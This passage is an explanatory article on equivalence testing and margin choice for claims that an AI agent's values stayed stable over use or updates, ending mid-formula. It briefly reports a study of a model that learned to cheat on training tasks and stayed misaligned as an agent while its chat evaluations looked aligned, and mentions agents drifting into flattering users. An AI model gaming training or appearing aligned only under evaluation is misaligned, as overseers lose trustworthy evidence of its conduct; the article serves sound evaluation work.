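# Equivalence testing for claims that an AI agent's values stayed stable

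## Why failing to find drift does not show stability

Equivalence testing is a statistical method for showing that any difference between two things is too small to matter. Drug regulators use it to decide whether a generic tablet can replace the original. A similar question now comes up for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps, often with tools and notes from earlier sessions. Developers would like to claim that an agent still acts on the same values after six weeks of use, after its memory fills up, or after an update to the underlying model.

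The usual evidence that an agent's values stayed stable is a before-and-after comparison. A team asks the agent a set of test questions, repeats them later, runs a standard significance test on the two sets of answers and reports "no significant change". That result does not establish stability, though readers tend to take it that way. A standard significance test can produce evidence of change, but when it produces none, the agent's values may have stayed the same, or they may have changed and the study was too small or too noisy to detect the change.

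A value score is a number that summarizes how an agent chooses in situations that bear on one value. If an agent takes the honest option in 82 of 100 dilemmas about honesty, its value score for honesty is 82 points. The reference condition is the version or state of the agent from which the team measures change, such as a fresh copy with an empty memory, run under the same settings. Drift is the true difference in value score between the agent after some period or change and that reference condition. A team can only estimate drift, and chance affects the estimate because language models sample their answers and agents with different histories differ from one another.

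### Twenty agents and a loss of three points

In an invented study, a developer deploys 20 copies of an agent for six weeks, each with its own user and its own growing memory. Every copy answers the same questions at the start and at the end, and the developer calculates the change in each copy's share of aligned answers. The share falls by 3 points on average. The changes have a standard deviation of 10 points, so it would be unremarkable for one copy to gain 7 points and another to lose 13.

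The developer can judge how far to trust the figure of −3 from its standard error, which measures how much the average would vary if the study were repeated with 20 new agents. The standard error equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of agents: $10/\sqrt{20} = 2.24$ points.

The significance test starts from the null hypothesis that drift is exactly zero. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of an average change at least as far from zero as the one observed. An average of −3 lies 1.34 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.20. If six weeks of use had no effect, about one study in five would still show a change at least this large in either direction. By convention, researchers call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so the developer reports no significant drift.

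That sentence is accurate but supports very little. According to *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017), the only formally correct conclusion from a p-value above the threshold is that the data are not surprising if the true effect is zero. The data may be equally unsurprising if the true effect is not zero. The p-value of 0.20 is also not the probability that the agent stayed stable, or the probability that it drifted.

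A confidence interval is more useful here because it gives the range of values for drift that are compatible with the data. If the study were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals constructed this way would contain the true value. For the 20 agents, the best estimate is a loss of 3 points, and the 95% interval runs from −7.7 to +1.7. The interval includes zero, which is why the test found nothing significant, but it also includes a loss of 7 points. A developer who would pull the agent from service over a loss of 5 points cannot decide from this study whether to do so.

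Even a p-value of 1.00 would not show stability. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, tested whether language-model agents in a giving game respond to the stated size of the population around them. When the prompt gave negative reports about a partner as a plain count, the estimated effect of population size on one model was 0.00, with a p-value of 1.00, from 216 decisions. Another regression, which adjusted for how agents behave without any report, gave a 95% interval of −0.62 to +0.29 for the corresponding coefficient. Wu and Xiao rightly call their count result "an absence of detected size-dependence rather than proof of equivalence".

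Researchers are often less careful. Lakens searched one psychology journal, *Social Psychological and Personality Science*, for the words "no effect" and found them in 108 articles. Almost all of these articles inferred that there was no effect from a non-significant result. He also cites a count from the *Journal of Applied Psychology*, where around 38% of articles with non-significant results accepted the null hypothesis.

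### Smaller studies find "no drift" more often

A study's power is the probability that it reaches the conclusion it was designed to reach, when that conclusion is true. For an ordinary significance test, this is the probability of detecting drift when drift exists. A test with low power will usually miss real drift, so a team that treats every failure to detect drift as a finding of stability will usually conclude that values stayed stable even when they drifted.

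The table below varies only the number of agents in the invented study. The middle columns assume that the developer again observes an average change of −3 points with a standard deviation of 10. The last column shows how often a study of that size would end in "no significant drift" if the true loss were 5 points.

| Agents | Standard error | p-value | 95% interval for drift | Chance of "no significant drift" if the true loss is 5 points |
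|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.47 | 0.54 | −15.4 to +9.4 | 86% |
| 20 | 2.24 | 0.20 | −7.7 to +1.7 | 44% |
| 80 | 1.12 | 0.009 | −5.2 to −0.8 | 1% |

The study with five agents cannot rule out a loss of 15 points or a gain of 9, yet it has the highest p-value. The study with 80 agents comes closest to showing that any loss is modest, but its developer has to report significant drift. Accepting "no significant change" as proof of stability therefore rewards developers for testing fewer agents with noisier questions. This can happen without bad faith, because agent runs cost money and a team trying to save money will tend towards a study like the one in the top row.

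*Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a chapter in Lakens's online textbook, gives a similar example with people. Researchers compare mood in two groups of 15, get average scores of 4.55 and 4.87 with a p-value of 0.42, and conclude that mood did not differ. With 200 people per group and the same averages and standard deviations, the p-value drops to 0.003.

Medical researchers have mistaken a failure to find a difference for evidence that there is none. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a trial comparing two treatments for bleeding veins, the drug octreotide and an injection procedure called sclerotherapy. A calculation in the trial's report had suggested that 1,800 patients were needed, but the investigators enrolled 100. With that sample, they had a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference they considered worthwhile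 existed. They found no significant difference and declared the treatments equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. Altman and Bland also discuss 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, given after a heart attack. Only five reached significance on their own, yet the pooled data showed a 22% reduction in deaths. They blame the non-significant trials for a long delay before doctors recognized streptokinase's value.

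### Why power computed afterwards does not help

A reader who knows about weak studies may ask the developer what power the study had. That is the right question before data collection, because the answer determines how many agents to run. After the data are in, people often answer it in a way that adds no information.

The most common version is called observed power. The analyst assumes that the observed effect and spread are the true ones, then computes how often a study like this would reach significance. For the 20 agents, assuming a true drift of −3 points and a standard deviation of 10 gives a power of about 25%. According to this argument, if the power had been high, the failure to find drift would have been good evidence that there was none.

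It can't come out high. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, showed that observed power is just the p-value in another form. For a one-sided test on normally distributed data with known spread, it equals

$$1 - \Phi(z_\alpha - z_p),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $z_\alpha$ is the threshold for significance and $z_p$ is the observed test statistic. The threshold is fixed and the test statistic determines the p-value, so nothing else about the data enters. A p-value of exactly 0.05 always gives an observed power of 50%, and any larger p-value gives less. Two-sided tests behave almost identically, though Hoenig and Heisey point out that one can construct oddly skewed tests in which the 50% figure fails. When they surveyed the literature they found articles recommending power calculations after the experiment in 19 applied journals, and at least two journals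 asked for them as a matter of policy.

Reasoning from observed power can also rank studies in the wrong order. Suppose a second invented study has 20 agents and the same average change of −3, but a smaller standard deviation of 7. Its p-value is about 0.07 and its observed power about 44%, compared with 0.20 and 25% in the first study. Someone who reasons from observed power must conclude that the second study supports zero drift more strongly, yet its 95% interval, from −6.3 to +0.3, barely includes zero. Hoenig and Heisey call this the power approach paradox.

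If a test had 97% power to detect a shift of 4 points and found nothing significant, it does not follow that the shift is smaller than 4. This version of the argument looks more respectable, but Hoenig and Heisey give a numerical counterexample. In their example, the observed average is 2 with a standard error of 1.0255, so the result just misses significance and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01. The power to detect a true value of 4 is about 97%, yet 4 lies inside the interval, so the data have not ruled it out. The power figure does not depend on the observed average, whereas the confidence interval does. Once an analyst has the interval, a power calculation adds nothing about the data in hand. The World Health Organization takes the same position on drug comparisons. In a passage quoted by the bioequivalence site BEBAC, it states that power need not be calculated after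 the study and that the relevant figure is the one calculated beforehand.

### Reversing the burden of proof

The ordinary test presumes that the agent did not drift and asks the data to overturn that presumption. For a developer who wants to claim stability, this grants the claim in advance. Equivalence testing swaps the two hypotheses. The developer first fixes the smallest effect of interest, the smallest drift that would matter for a decision about the agent, and does so before seeing any data. This sets the equivalence margin, the range around zero within which drift counts as negligible. Writing $\Delta$ for the smallest effect of interest:

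- null hypothesis: drift is at or below $-\Delta$, or at or above $+\Delta$;
- alternative hypothesis: drift lies between $-\Delta$ and $+\Delta$.

In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that harmful drift occurred, and the developer can call the agent's values stable only after rejecting it. The standard procedure uses two one-sided tests. If only a decline would matter, one of them is enough.

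Under this rule, a weak study makes it harder for the person who ran it to claim stability. With a margin of 5 points, also an invented figure, the studies with 5 and 20 agents both fail because neither can exclude a loss of more than 5 points. The study with 80 agents passes, even though its p-value against zero drift was 0.009. The agents probably did lose a little, but the data show that the loss is smaller than the one the developer had said would matter. No finite sample can establish that the loss is exactly zero.

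With the null hypothesis reversed, honest developers with small budgets will sometimes fail to earn the label for agents that really are stable. Whether that is acceptable depends on which error is worse. Hoenig and Heisey argue that in public health and regulation it is often more important to guard against declaring no difference when one exists, and that analysts frequently don't realize they can choose the null hypothesis. Their argument seems to carry over to an agent with access to people's accounts or medical records. A developer who can't reject the null hypothesis in an equivalence test has shown neither stability nor drift. Harms and Lakens (2018), in *Making 'null effects' informative*, make the corresponding point about the ordinary test, which on its own can't distinguish "too small to matter" from "inconclusive".

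The method comes from drug trials. Statisticians had described the general problem by 1954, and it became pressing when manufacturers of generic drugs had to show that their product reaches the bloodstream to the same extent as the original. For years, the standard way to show this was to find no significant difference at the 0.05 level and estimate that the test had at least 80% power to detect a difference large enough to matter. The US Food and Drug Administration used a rule of this kind, which BEBAC dates to 1972. Donald Schuirmann, a statistician at the agency, criticized it in detail in 1987.

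Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, worked through a case with a margin of 20 units and 10 degrees of freedom, roughly a trial with 12 subjects. If the two products differ by 10 units with a standard error of 6, the old rule declares them equivalent, but if the same difference is measured more precisely, with a standard error of 2, it does not. The two one-sided tests sensibly reverse both verdicts. The imprecise study fails because it can't quite exclude a difference of 20 units, and the precise study passes easily. Schuirmann also found that the old rule did not control the error that regulators cared about. Its highest chance of passing products that truly differed by the full margin was 6.0% with 10 degrees of freedom and 9.6% with 40, and it climbs towards 20% as studies grow. According to BEBAC, guidelines worldwide have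 since 1992 required the confidence interval to lie inside the margin, which is the same as passing both one-sided tests.

### Running the reference at the same time

The calculations above assume that the six weeks of use are the only difference between the first measurement and the second. A drug company can store its reference tablet, but a developer whose agent calls a commercial model over the internet can't be sure the model will stay the same, because the provider can change what it serves under the same name.

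Wu and Xiao encountered this in the summer of 2026. In their game, an agent can transfer one credit to a partner, who then receives three. When agents had no information about the partner, the share that gave rose from roughly 0.6 to 0.93 within days. Wu and Xiao report that the model string, the name they used to request the model, had not changed. Each decision took place in its own session with no shared context, so accumulated memory cannot explain any of the rise.

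The cause of the 33-point gap is less clear. The paper's list of models shows that the label "primary engine" covers Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 12 July and Claude Sonnet 5 from 13 July, and there is no record of which model answered the earliest calls. Most conditions also have 24 decisions each, so a rate near 0.6 has a standard error of about 10 points. Chance could explain part of the gap, though hardly all of it. A silent update by the provider, a change of model behind the label, and sampling noise are all possible. Which it was matters little for testing stability, because any of them would contaminate a comparison between an old score and a new one.

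The contamination can hide drift as easily as it can invent it. Suppose, with invented numbers once more, that an agent scores 80 at the start and 79 after six weeks. That looks like stability. The developer then runs a fresh copy with an empty memory in the sixth week, and the fresh copy scores 86. The underlying model has moved up by 6 points in the meantime, and the agent with six weeks of memories is 7 points below where it would be without them. The estimate of drift has to be

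$$\text{score of the used agent now} - \text{score of the reference now},$$

with both measured in the same days, on the same questions and at the same settings, so that whatever the provider changed affects both terms. It is also worth logging the model identity that the provider returns with each call, which Wu and Xiao began doing after their first batch.

Every reported comparison uses a single snapshot of a model, and the differences between conditions were steadier across snapshots than the raw levels. On different snapshots, the model was less generous after a report that its partner had previously refused to give, while the same report about a third party had no detectable effect. But a strong response to evidence in percentages appeared on one snapshot and not on another. A reference run at the same time therefore removes shifts that affect both versions equally, but the effect of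 memory may still differ from one snapshot to the next.

Comparing a used agent with a fresh copy on the same day also narrows what the developer can claim, because it isolates the effect of use and leaves out anything the provider did to both. To claim that an update left the agent's values intact, a developer needs to run the version from before the update alongside the new one. Once the provider has withdrawn the earlier version, only its old scores remain, and they have the weakness shown by Wu and Xiao's giving rates.

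## Choosing the smallest value shift that matters

In the example of the deployed agents, the verdict depended on the invented margin of 5 points. The test compares the margin with the 90% confidence interval, which runs from −4.9 to −1.1 for the study with 80 agents. The developer can therefore claim stability with a margin of 5 points but not with a margin of 4.

In 1954, the statisticians Hodges and Lehmann asked for a margin representing "the smallest difference of practical interest", as quoted in *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*. There is no formula for this margin. EMA, the European Union's medicines regulator, tells drug companies to justify theirs on both clinical and statistical grounds and adds that no rule covers every clinical situation. A developer of AI agents can base the margin on the harm that people would tolerate, the conduct that accompanies a given shift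 in score, the improvement that alignment training produced, or the spread of the scores. These four methods can give margins that differ by a factor of a hundred or more for the same agent.

### Working back from tolerable harm

Suppose a customer-service agent makes 1,000,000 consequential decisions a month, such as granting refunds and changing account records. The company that runs it decides that it would accept at most 200 additional harmful decisions a month. Dividing the tolerable number by the number of decisions gives the margin:

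$$\Delta = \frac{200}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.02 \text{ percentage points}.$$

This is 250 times narrower than 5 points. At this volume, a 5-point loss would mean 50,000 additional harmful decisions a month.

The division assumes that a fall of one point in the value score means one more harmful decision in every hundred. That is rarely true, because value tests consist of dilemmas and most refund requests don't involve one. The company should count only the decisions in which the value is at stake:

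$$\Delta = \frac{H}{N \times q},$$

where $H$ is the tolerable number of extra harmful decisions, $N$ is the number of decisions and $q$ is the share of them that resemble the test questions. If $q$ is 1%, the 200 harmful decisions fall among 10,000 relevant ones and the margin becomes 2 points. The estimate of $q$ has widened the margin a hundredfold, so the company should take as much care over it as over the 200. It can ask reviewers to read a random sample of logged decisions and mark those in which the agent had to weigh, say, honesty against a sale. Even then, the calculation assumes that the agent behaves in those cases as it does on the test.

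Choosing the tolerable number requires a judgment about harm. Each kind of harm needs its own number, because disclosing 200 medical records could ruin lives, while 200 late refunds are a nuisance. The company chooses the number but its customers bear most of the harm, which is a reason to publish the number. The margin also shrinks as usage grows. If the agent makes twice as many decisions next year, the tolerable loss per decision halves, and a stability claim that was adequate at the old volume may no longer be.

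### Anchoring the score to conduct

Medical researchers have a similar difficulty with questionnaires about pain, fatigue or mobility. If a patient's pain rating falls from 5 to 3 on a ten-point scale, researchers can't tell from the numbers alone whether the change matters to the patient. They therefore look for the minimal important change, the smallest change in score that patients, clinicians or others involved consider important. They find it with an anchor, an outside measure of whether something important changed. The anchor is usually a question about whether patients feel much worse, a little worse, the same, a little better or much better.

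*Minimal changes in health status questionnaires* (de Vet, Terwee and colleagues, 2006) describes two common ways to calculate the minimal important change from the anchor. One, the mean-change method, averages the score changes of patients who report a small but important change. If patients who feel "a little better" gained 6 points on average, the minimal important change is 6 points.

The ROC method, named after the receiver operating characteristic curve used to assess diagnostic tests, treats the change in score as a test for whether a patient has changed importantly. For each possible cut-off, the researcher calculates the sensitivity (the share of importantly changed patients whose scores moved by at least that much) and the specificity (the share of other patients whose scores moved less). The minimal important change is the cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity,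 and therefore the lowest sum of the rates of missed changes and false alarms.

A developer can't use the agent's answer in place of the patient's. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that the parameters that may have changed also produce the model's description of itself, so the anchor has to be the agent's behavior. The developer can create versions of the agent with known amounts of drift, for example by training copies on growing shares of bad examples or by filling their memories with growing shares of conversations that reward dishonesty. Each version then takes the value test and carries out a set of realistic tasks. Reviewers who don't know which version they are looking at count the harmful acts.

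For the customer-service agent, invented results might look like this:

| Version | Fall in value score (points) | Harmful acts per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 2 |
| Lightly altered | 1 | 2 |
| Moderately altered | 2 | 4 |
| Strongly altered | 4 | 9 |
| Very strongly altered | 8 | 25 |

If the company would withdraw an agent that commits more than 5 harmful acts per 1,000 tasks, linear interpolation between the neighboring rows gives a margin of about 2.4 points. This margin is less precise than it looks, because 4 harmful acts in 1,000 tasks are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 10 per 1,000. Real anchors have the same weakness. Kaplan fine-tuned small open models on known doses of harmful medical advice. One model's score fell 4.7 points, and it gave harmful advice on 8% of medical questions, but the 90% interval for the change in score runs from −9.2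 to +0.3.

The choice of altered versions can also distort the result. *Anchor-based minimal important difference values are often sensitive to the distribution* (Vach and Saxer, 2024) simulated medical studies in which patients always classified a change in score as "better" or "not better" in the same way, and only the typical size of the changes differed between studies. A sound method should have given the same answer each time, but five of the six methods tested did not. When the average change rose from 0 to 6 points, with a standard deviation of 2, the ROC threshold rose from less than 1 to more than 5, and the mean-change threshold rose from about 0 to 4.

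Producing mostly heavily altered agents could therefore be enough to give a developer a wide margin. The method that gave consistent results in the simulations estimates the probability that a patient reports an improvement for each change in score. It then takes the change at which this probability reaches 50%, which was always about 2.5 points. For agents, the developer can likewise fit a curve of misconduct against drift and find where it crosses a chosen limit. A company might set that limit at 5% instead of 50%, which would give the shift at which one altered version in twenty behaves unacceptably.

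Different anchors can give very different thresholds for the same questionnaire. *The anchor design of anchor-based method* (Zhang, Xi and Huang, 2023) reviewed 340 medical studies and found that published thresholds for the physical half of the SF-36, a general health questionnaire, ranged from 2 to 17.4 points. Nearly all the studies relied on subjective anchors such as patients' ratings. The paper recommends objective anchors where they exist and more than one anchor where possible. For AI agents, logs can provide objective anchors because they record actions, such as whether an agent sent money or opened a file.

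The hardest problem is that drift created in the laboratory may not resemble drift that arises in use. A copy trained on bad medical advice and an agent that has picked up a habit of flattering its user over six weeks could lose the same 4 points but do quite different damage. It would be prudent to create drift in several ways and use the narrowest resulting margin.

### Stated values and actual choices

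Anchoring works only if the score and the conduct change together. Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to check that the correlation between the anchor and the change in score exceeds 0.3, but almost half of the studies they reviewed did not assess it. That threshold is lenient for an agent with access to bank accounts, because at a correlation of 0.3, differences in score account for only 9% of the variance in conduct.

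The check matters especially when the value score comes from asking a model what it values. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), language models and human participants completed the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which asks how much the respondent identifies with short descriptions of people, and then chose between courses of action in scenarios. In both groups, reported values corresponded only weakly to the values expressed in choices. The models also became less consistent when instructed to act out a value as a persona, although they could reliably tell which action went with which value.

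*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites similar findings. It reports that Shen and colleagues (2025) found substantial divergence between stated values and actions, and that Gu and colleagues (2025) found substantial divergence between stated and revealed preferences. It also cites Rozen and colleagues, who found that how coherent a model's values appear depends strongly on how the researcher elicits them.

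These comparisons describe a model at one point in time, but a margin applies to change over time. A model could overstate its honesty by the same amount every month, and its stated score would still fall when its conduct got worse. Questionnaires may therefore still be useful for measuring drift, though the evidence leaves no reason to assume that they are.

Kaplan cites a more relevant case, a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of a model that had learned to cheat on its training tasks and had become misaligned more broadly. Further safety training with chat-style prompts made its answers to chat evaluations look aligned, but the misalignment persisted when it worked as an agent. A developer who set a margin of 2 points on chat questions would have learned almost nothing about what that model would do with tools.

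A developer who wants to make claims about an agent's conduct should therefore set the margin on a score based on the agent's choices within tasks. If only a questionnaire is available, the developer should claim only that the agent's *stated* values stayed within the margin.

### Preserving part of what training achieved

Drug regulators often have to judge a new medicine without comparing it with a placebo. When a serious disease already has an effective treatment, doctors can't ethically withhold it, so they compare the new drug with the existing one. This kind of study, called a non-inferiority trial, is meant to show that the new drug is not worse by more than a fixed margin.

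The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) distinguishes two margins. M1 is the entire effect that the existing drug has over placebo. If the new drug is worse than the existing one by less than M1, it still has some effect. M2 is usually smaller, and companies and regulators set it by clinical judgment so that the new drug keeps enough of the benefit. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (Gladstone and Vach, 2014) states that the aim is typically to preserve at least 50% of the effect.

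For an agent, the counterpart of the drug's effect is the improvement from alignment training. Suppose this training raised the share of aligned answers from 60% to 95%. M1 is then 35 points. If the developer insists that 90% of the gain must survive, the agent may lose the remaining tenth:

$$M_2 = (1 - 0.90) \times (95 - 60) = 3.5 \text{ points}.$$

A requirement to keep 90% still allows an agent to fall from 95% to 91.5%, which raises its rate of non-aligned answers by 70%, from 5% to 8.5%. With the 50% common in medicine, the margin would be 17.5 points, and non-aligned answers could become 4.5 times as frequent.

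The trial has no placebo group, so regulators estimate M1 from earlier trials and assume that the existing drug worked as well in this one. If it didn't, a new drug that performs about as well may be no better than a placebo. A developer who still has the model from before alignment training can avoid this assumption by testing both versions on the same questions in the same week. If the earlier version also scores 95%, the questions don't measure what the training changed, and staying within any margin on that test would be weak evidence that the model's values stayed stable. Outside evaluators rarely have access to the earlier version, so they have to rely on the developer's figures.

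EFSPI, a European federation of pharmaceutical statisticians, commented on the FDA's 2010 draft guidance that the choice of what fraction to preserve was subjective and often not well understood. It proposed that meeting M1 should be enough. The FDA kept its definition of M2 in the final version despite complaints that it was unclear and subjective, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet. The FDA's reason was that a drug with some effect may still not have a clinically acceptable one. This applies even more strongly to agents, because a developer who used M1 alone could certify an agent that had lost nearly everything it gained from alignment training.

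Drug researchers have often chosen wide margins. Gladstone and Vach collected 174 non-inferiority trials, and in those that counted successes and failures, the median margin was 10 percentage points. They then simulated how well such margins exclude inferior treatments. In a scenario they considered moderate, 69% of the treatments entering trials were truly worse than the standard, and on average 52% of those that passed were worse too. These figures depend on the assumed mix of good and bad treatments, but they illustrate the FDA's point that a drug can be demonstrably inferior and still meet the margin.

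A similar method compares the margin with a known gap between systems. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 points to test whether eight models were equivalent on a score called fidelity deviation, because the gap between them and a separate high-fidelity group was 30 to 48 points. The paper describes 5 points as an order of magnitude smaller, which is accurate for the largest gap, but the smallest is only six times the margin. It also gives results for margins of 3 and 7 points, so readers can check whether the choice matters. This reasoning suits a customer choosing between models, but a hospital could not use it to work out how many extra errors a 5-point difference would cause.

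The general weakness of preserving a proportion of the training gain is that the margin depends on how much the training achieved. If training raised honesty by 35 points and respect for privacy by 2, the 90% rule allows a loss of 3.5 points in honesty and 0.2 in privacy, even if lapses in honesty do more damage. The FDA states that its guidance does not cover the evaluation of a drug's safety, and harmful conduct by an agent is closer to a side effect than to a lost benefit.

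### Multiples of the standard deviation

When researchers have no anchor and no estimate of harm, they often express the margin as a fraction of the standard deviation, commonly 0.2 or 0.5, which bases it only on the spread of the scores. Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, tested whether experts score coherent and deliberately incoherent translations alike. They fixed a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale in advance, about 0.2 standard deviations. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) set a margin of 0.25 points on a five-point rating scale and defended it as stricter than half a standard deviation, which would have been 0.44. Its 90% interval, from +0.002 to +0.229, fell within the margin, but the comparison with 0.44 doesn't establish whether a listener would care about a quarter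 of a point.

The half-standard-deviation rule owes much of its standing to a review by Norman and colleagues. According to de Vet and colleagues, the review covered 38 medical studies and found that minimal important changes were usually close to half a standard deviation. Norman and colleagues attributed the pattern to the limits of human perception, since people can distinguish differences of roughly one part in seven. De Vet and colleagues reply that this makes half a standard deviation a threshold for *noticing* a change, which is not the same as the change being important. For an agent's value score, even the perceptual explanation fails, because the users who suffer from drift never see the score.

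The rule can reward inconsistent agents with a wider margin. The changes in the earlier example had a standard deviation of 10 points, so half a standard deviation gives a margin of 5 points. If the changes had varied twice as much, the margin would have been 10. A developer could also widen the margin by asking fewer questions, because a shorter test produces noisier scores. The margin would widen in both cases even though each lost point would do users just as much harm.

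The margin also depends on which standard deviation is used. If the starting scores have a standard deviation of 14 points and the changes have one of 10, half of each gives margins of 7 and 5 points. A margin set this way can help when planning a first study of a new score that nobody yet knows how to interpret, but it can't support a claim that any remaining drift is harmless.

### When a study can't detect the drift that matters

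Medical researchers also calculate a minimal detectable change, the smallest change in score that exceeds measurement error. It answers a question about the instrument, while the minimal important change answers a question about people's interests. For a single patient, or a single agent, de Vet and colleagues give the formula

$$\text{MDC} = 1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times \text{SEM}, \qquad \text{SEM} = \text{SD}\sqrt{1 - R}.$$

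SEM, the standard error of measurement, is how much repeated scores would vary if nothing had changed. SD is the standard deviation of scores across agents. $R$ is the reliability of the test, which is 1 when it ranks unchanged agents identically every time. The 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence interval, and the $\sqrt{2}$ accounts for a change involving two measurements, each with its own error.

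With a standard deviation of 10 points and a reliability of 0.75, the standard error of measurement is 5 points and the minimal detectable change is 13.9 points. A developer using this test to monitor one agent could not distinguish a 10-point loss from noise. Averaging over 100 agents reduces the measurement error to a tenth and the minimal detectable change to about 1.4 points, provided that the errors are independent and all the agents drift by the same amount.

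The smallest change a test can reliably detect can easily be larger than the smallest change that matters. In Kaplan's comparison with the 4.7-point fall, drift would have had to reach 8.0 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time. The share of harmful medical answers had risen from 0% to 8% before the score could reliably show a change.

A developer in this position may be tempted to raise the margin to whatever the study can manage. That turns a limit of the study into a statement about what users should put up with. There are better options:

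- **Collect more data.** Halving the detectable drift takes about four times as many independent units, which for most stability claims means four times as many agents.
- **Use more sensitive questions.** If the reference agent already gives the aligned answer to nearly every question, a gain can't show, and questions that even a changed agent would answer correctly add cost without revealing a loss.
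- **Reduce the exposure.** The customer-service agent had a margin of 2 points because 200 tolerable harms fell among 10,000 relevant decisions. If staff catch three out of four harmful decisions before they take effect, the same 200 harms allow a margin of 8 points.

The last option is a legitimate way to widen the margin, because it reduces the damage done by each lost point. It also makes the stability claim conditional on the checks. If the company later dismisses the reviewers, the margin returns to 2 points.

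If none of this is feasible, the developer should keep the margin and report that the study could not rule out drift large enough to matter. This is uncomfortable to publish about a product, but users will know which risk remains.

### Losses, gains and different values

The lower and upper limits don't have to be equally far from zero. Each of the two one-sided tests compares the data with its own limit, so the same method works for a range from −2 to +6 points. Some medical evidence suggests that the smallest change that matters depends on its direction. De Vet and colleagues cite a study in which cancer patients who felt worse had considerably larger changes in score than patients who reported a comparable improvement, although other studies found the same threshold in both directions.

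Developers usually set unequal limits for agents because a loss does more harm than a gain. A developer who runs only the non-inferiority test, against the lower limit, should claim only that the agent's values got no worse, since a claim that they stayed stable also requires testing against an upper limit. An upper limit is useful when a rising score could hide a problem. For example, an agent that refuses more harmful requests on a test may also have started to refuse legitimate ones.

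The smallest shift that matters also depends on the starting score. Patients with severe back pain need a larger change on a disability questionnaire than patients with mild pain before they consider it important. For an agent, a drop in aligned choices from 99.9% to 98.9% multiplies the non-aligned choices by eleven, while a drop from 60% to 59% increases them by only 2.5%. A margin in percentage points therefore means little without the reference condition's score.

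It follows that each value needs its own margin. For the customer-service agent, a company might fix the following invented limits before testing:

| Value | Reference score | Largest tolerable loss | Largest tolerable gain | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting customer records | 99.8% | 0.1 points | No limit | Nobody can undo a disclosure |
| Honesty about product faults | 95% | 2 points | No limit | Customers lose money but can get refunds |
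| Declining harmful requests | 92% | 2 points | 4 points | Excessive refusals hurt legitimate customers |
| Following customers' style preferences | 70% | 8 points | 8 points | Customers can correct the agent |

A company that wants to claim stability for all four values has to pass the equivalence test on every row. Testing the average would be a mistake, because a 10-point drop in one of ten equally weighted values lowers the average by only one point. Values do move separately. In Kaplan's experiments, the same harmful training shifted a model's self-interest much more than its acceptance of human oversight.

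### The objection that every margin is arbitrary

A skeptic can fairly say that two competent teams will choose different margins, and that a team with a commercial interest will choose one it can pass. Small differences in the margin can reverse a result. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language-model designs by their prediction error. Five pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and all ten were with a margin of 0.03. Sometimes the reasons for a margin are missing. *The Organization of Inference* (2026) used a margin of 10 percentage points in success rate and acknowledges that the project's archived materials contain no justification based on deployment costs or statistical power.

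The objection is right that statistics can't determine whether 200 harmful decisions a month are acceptable. But a developer who refuses to name a margin still uses one, because a claim of "no significant change" has an implicit margin that depends on the sample size. In the invented studies of deployed agents, a result counted as non-significant if the average change was smaller than 12.4 points with 5 agents, 4.7 points with 20 agents and 2.2 points with 80. These limits followed from how many agents the developer paid to test, not from a decision about how large a loss users could accept, and readers of the claim would have to reconstruct them.

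For the customer-service agent, the calculation from tolerable harm gave a margin of 2 points, the anchor gave 2.4, the preserved gain gave 3.5 and half a standard deviation gave 5. The developer should choose 2 points because that margin is based on what happens to customers. Stating the margin explicitly also lets critics dispute it. For example, someone who thinks the company should tolerate only 100 extra harmful decisions can halve the margin to 1 point and check whether the conclusion still holds.

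Some researchers avoid choosing a margin by reporting the smallest one their data would support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) did so with more than eleven thousand paired trials, explaining that this meant the researchers did not have to choose the margin themselves. Readers can then compare the figure with the largest shift they would tolerate. However, *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) cautions about its own results that a margin derived from the data is only an exclusion bound, which states which effects the data rule out, and not a declaration of equivalence. Whoever decides whether the agent stays in service still needs to know how large a loss would be too large, and their answer is more credible if they wrote it down before seeing the bound.

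## Running the two one-sided tests and reading the result

An equivalence test needs three numbers: the observed average change $d$, its standard error $SE$ and the margin $m$, which the earlier formulas wrote as $\Delta$. The null hypothesis has two parts, that drift is at or below $-m$ and that it is at or above $+m$, and each part has its own test statistic:

$$t_{\text{lower}} = \frac{d + m}{SE}, \qquad t_{\text{upper}} = \frac{d - m}{SE}.$$

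The lower statistic measures how many standard errors the observed change lies above $-m$, and the upper statistic measures the same distance from $+m$. If $m$ is zero, both equal $d/SE$, the statistic of an ordinary significance test. The developer rejects a loss of $m$ or more if $t_{\text{lower}}$ is above a critical value, and rejects a gain of $m$ or more if $t_{\text{upper}}$ is below minus that value. At the 5% level, the critical value is 1.73 for 20 agents and 1.66 for 100, and it approaches 1.645 as the number of agents grows.

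The standard error depends on the design. Suppose each used agent has a partner in the reference condition, such as a copy restored from its state on the day of deployment and run in the same week. According to Lakens, the standard error for $n$ pairs is then

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{SD_1^2 + SD_2^2 - 2r \, SD_1 SD_2}{n}},$$

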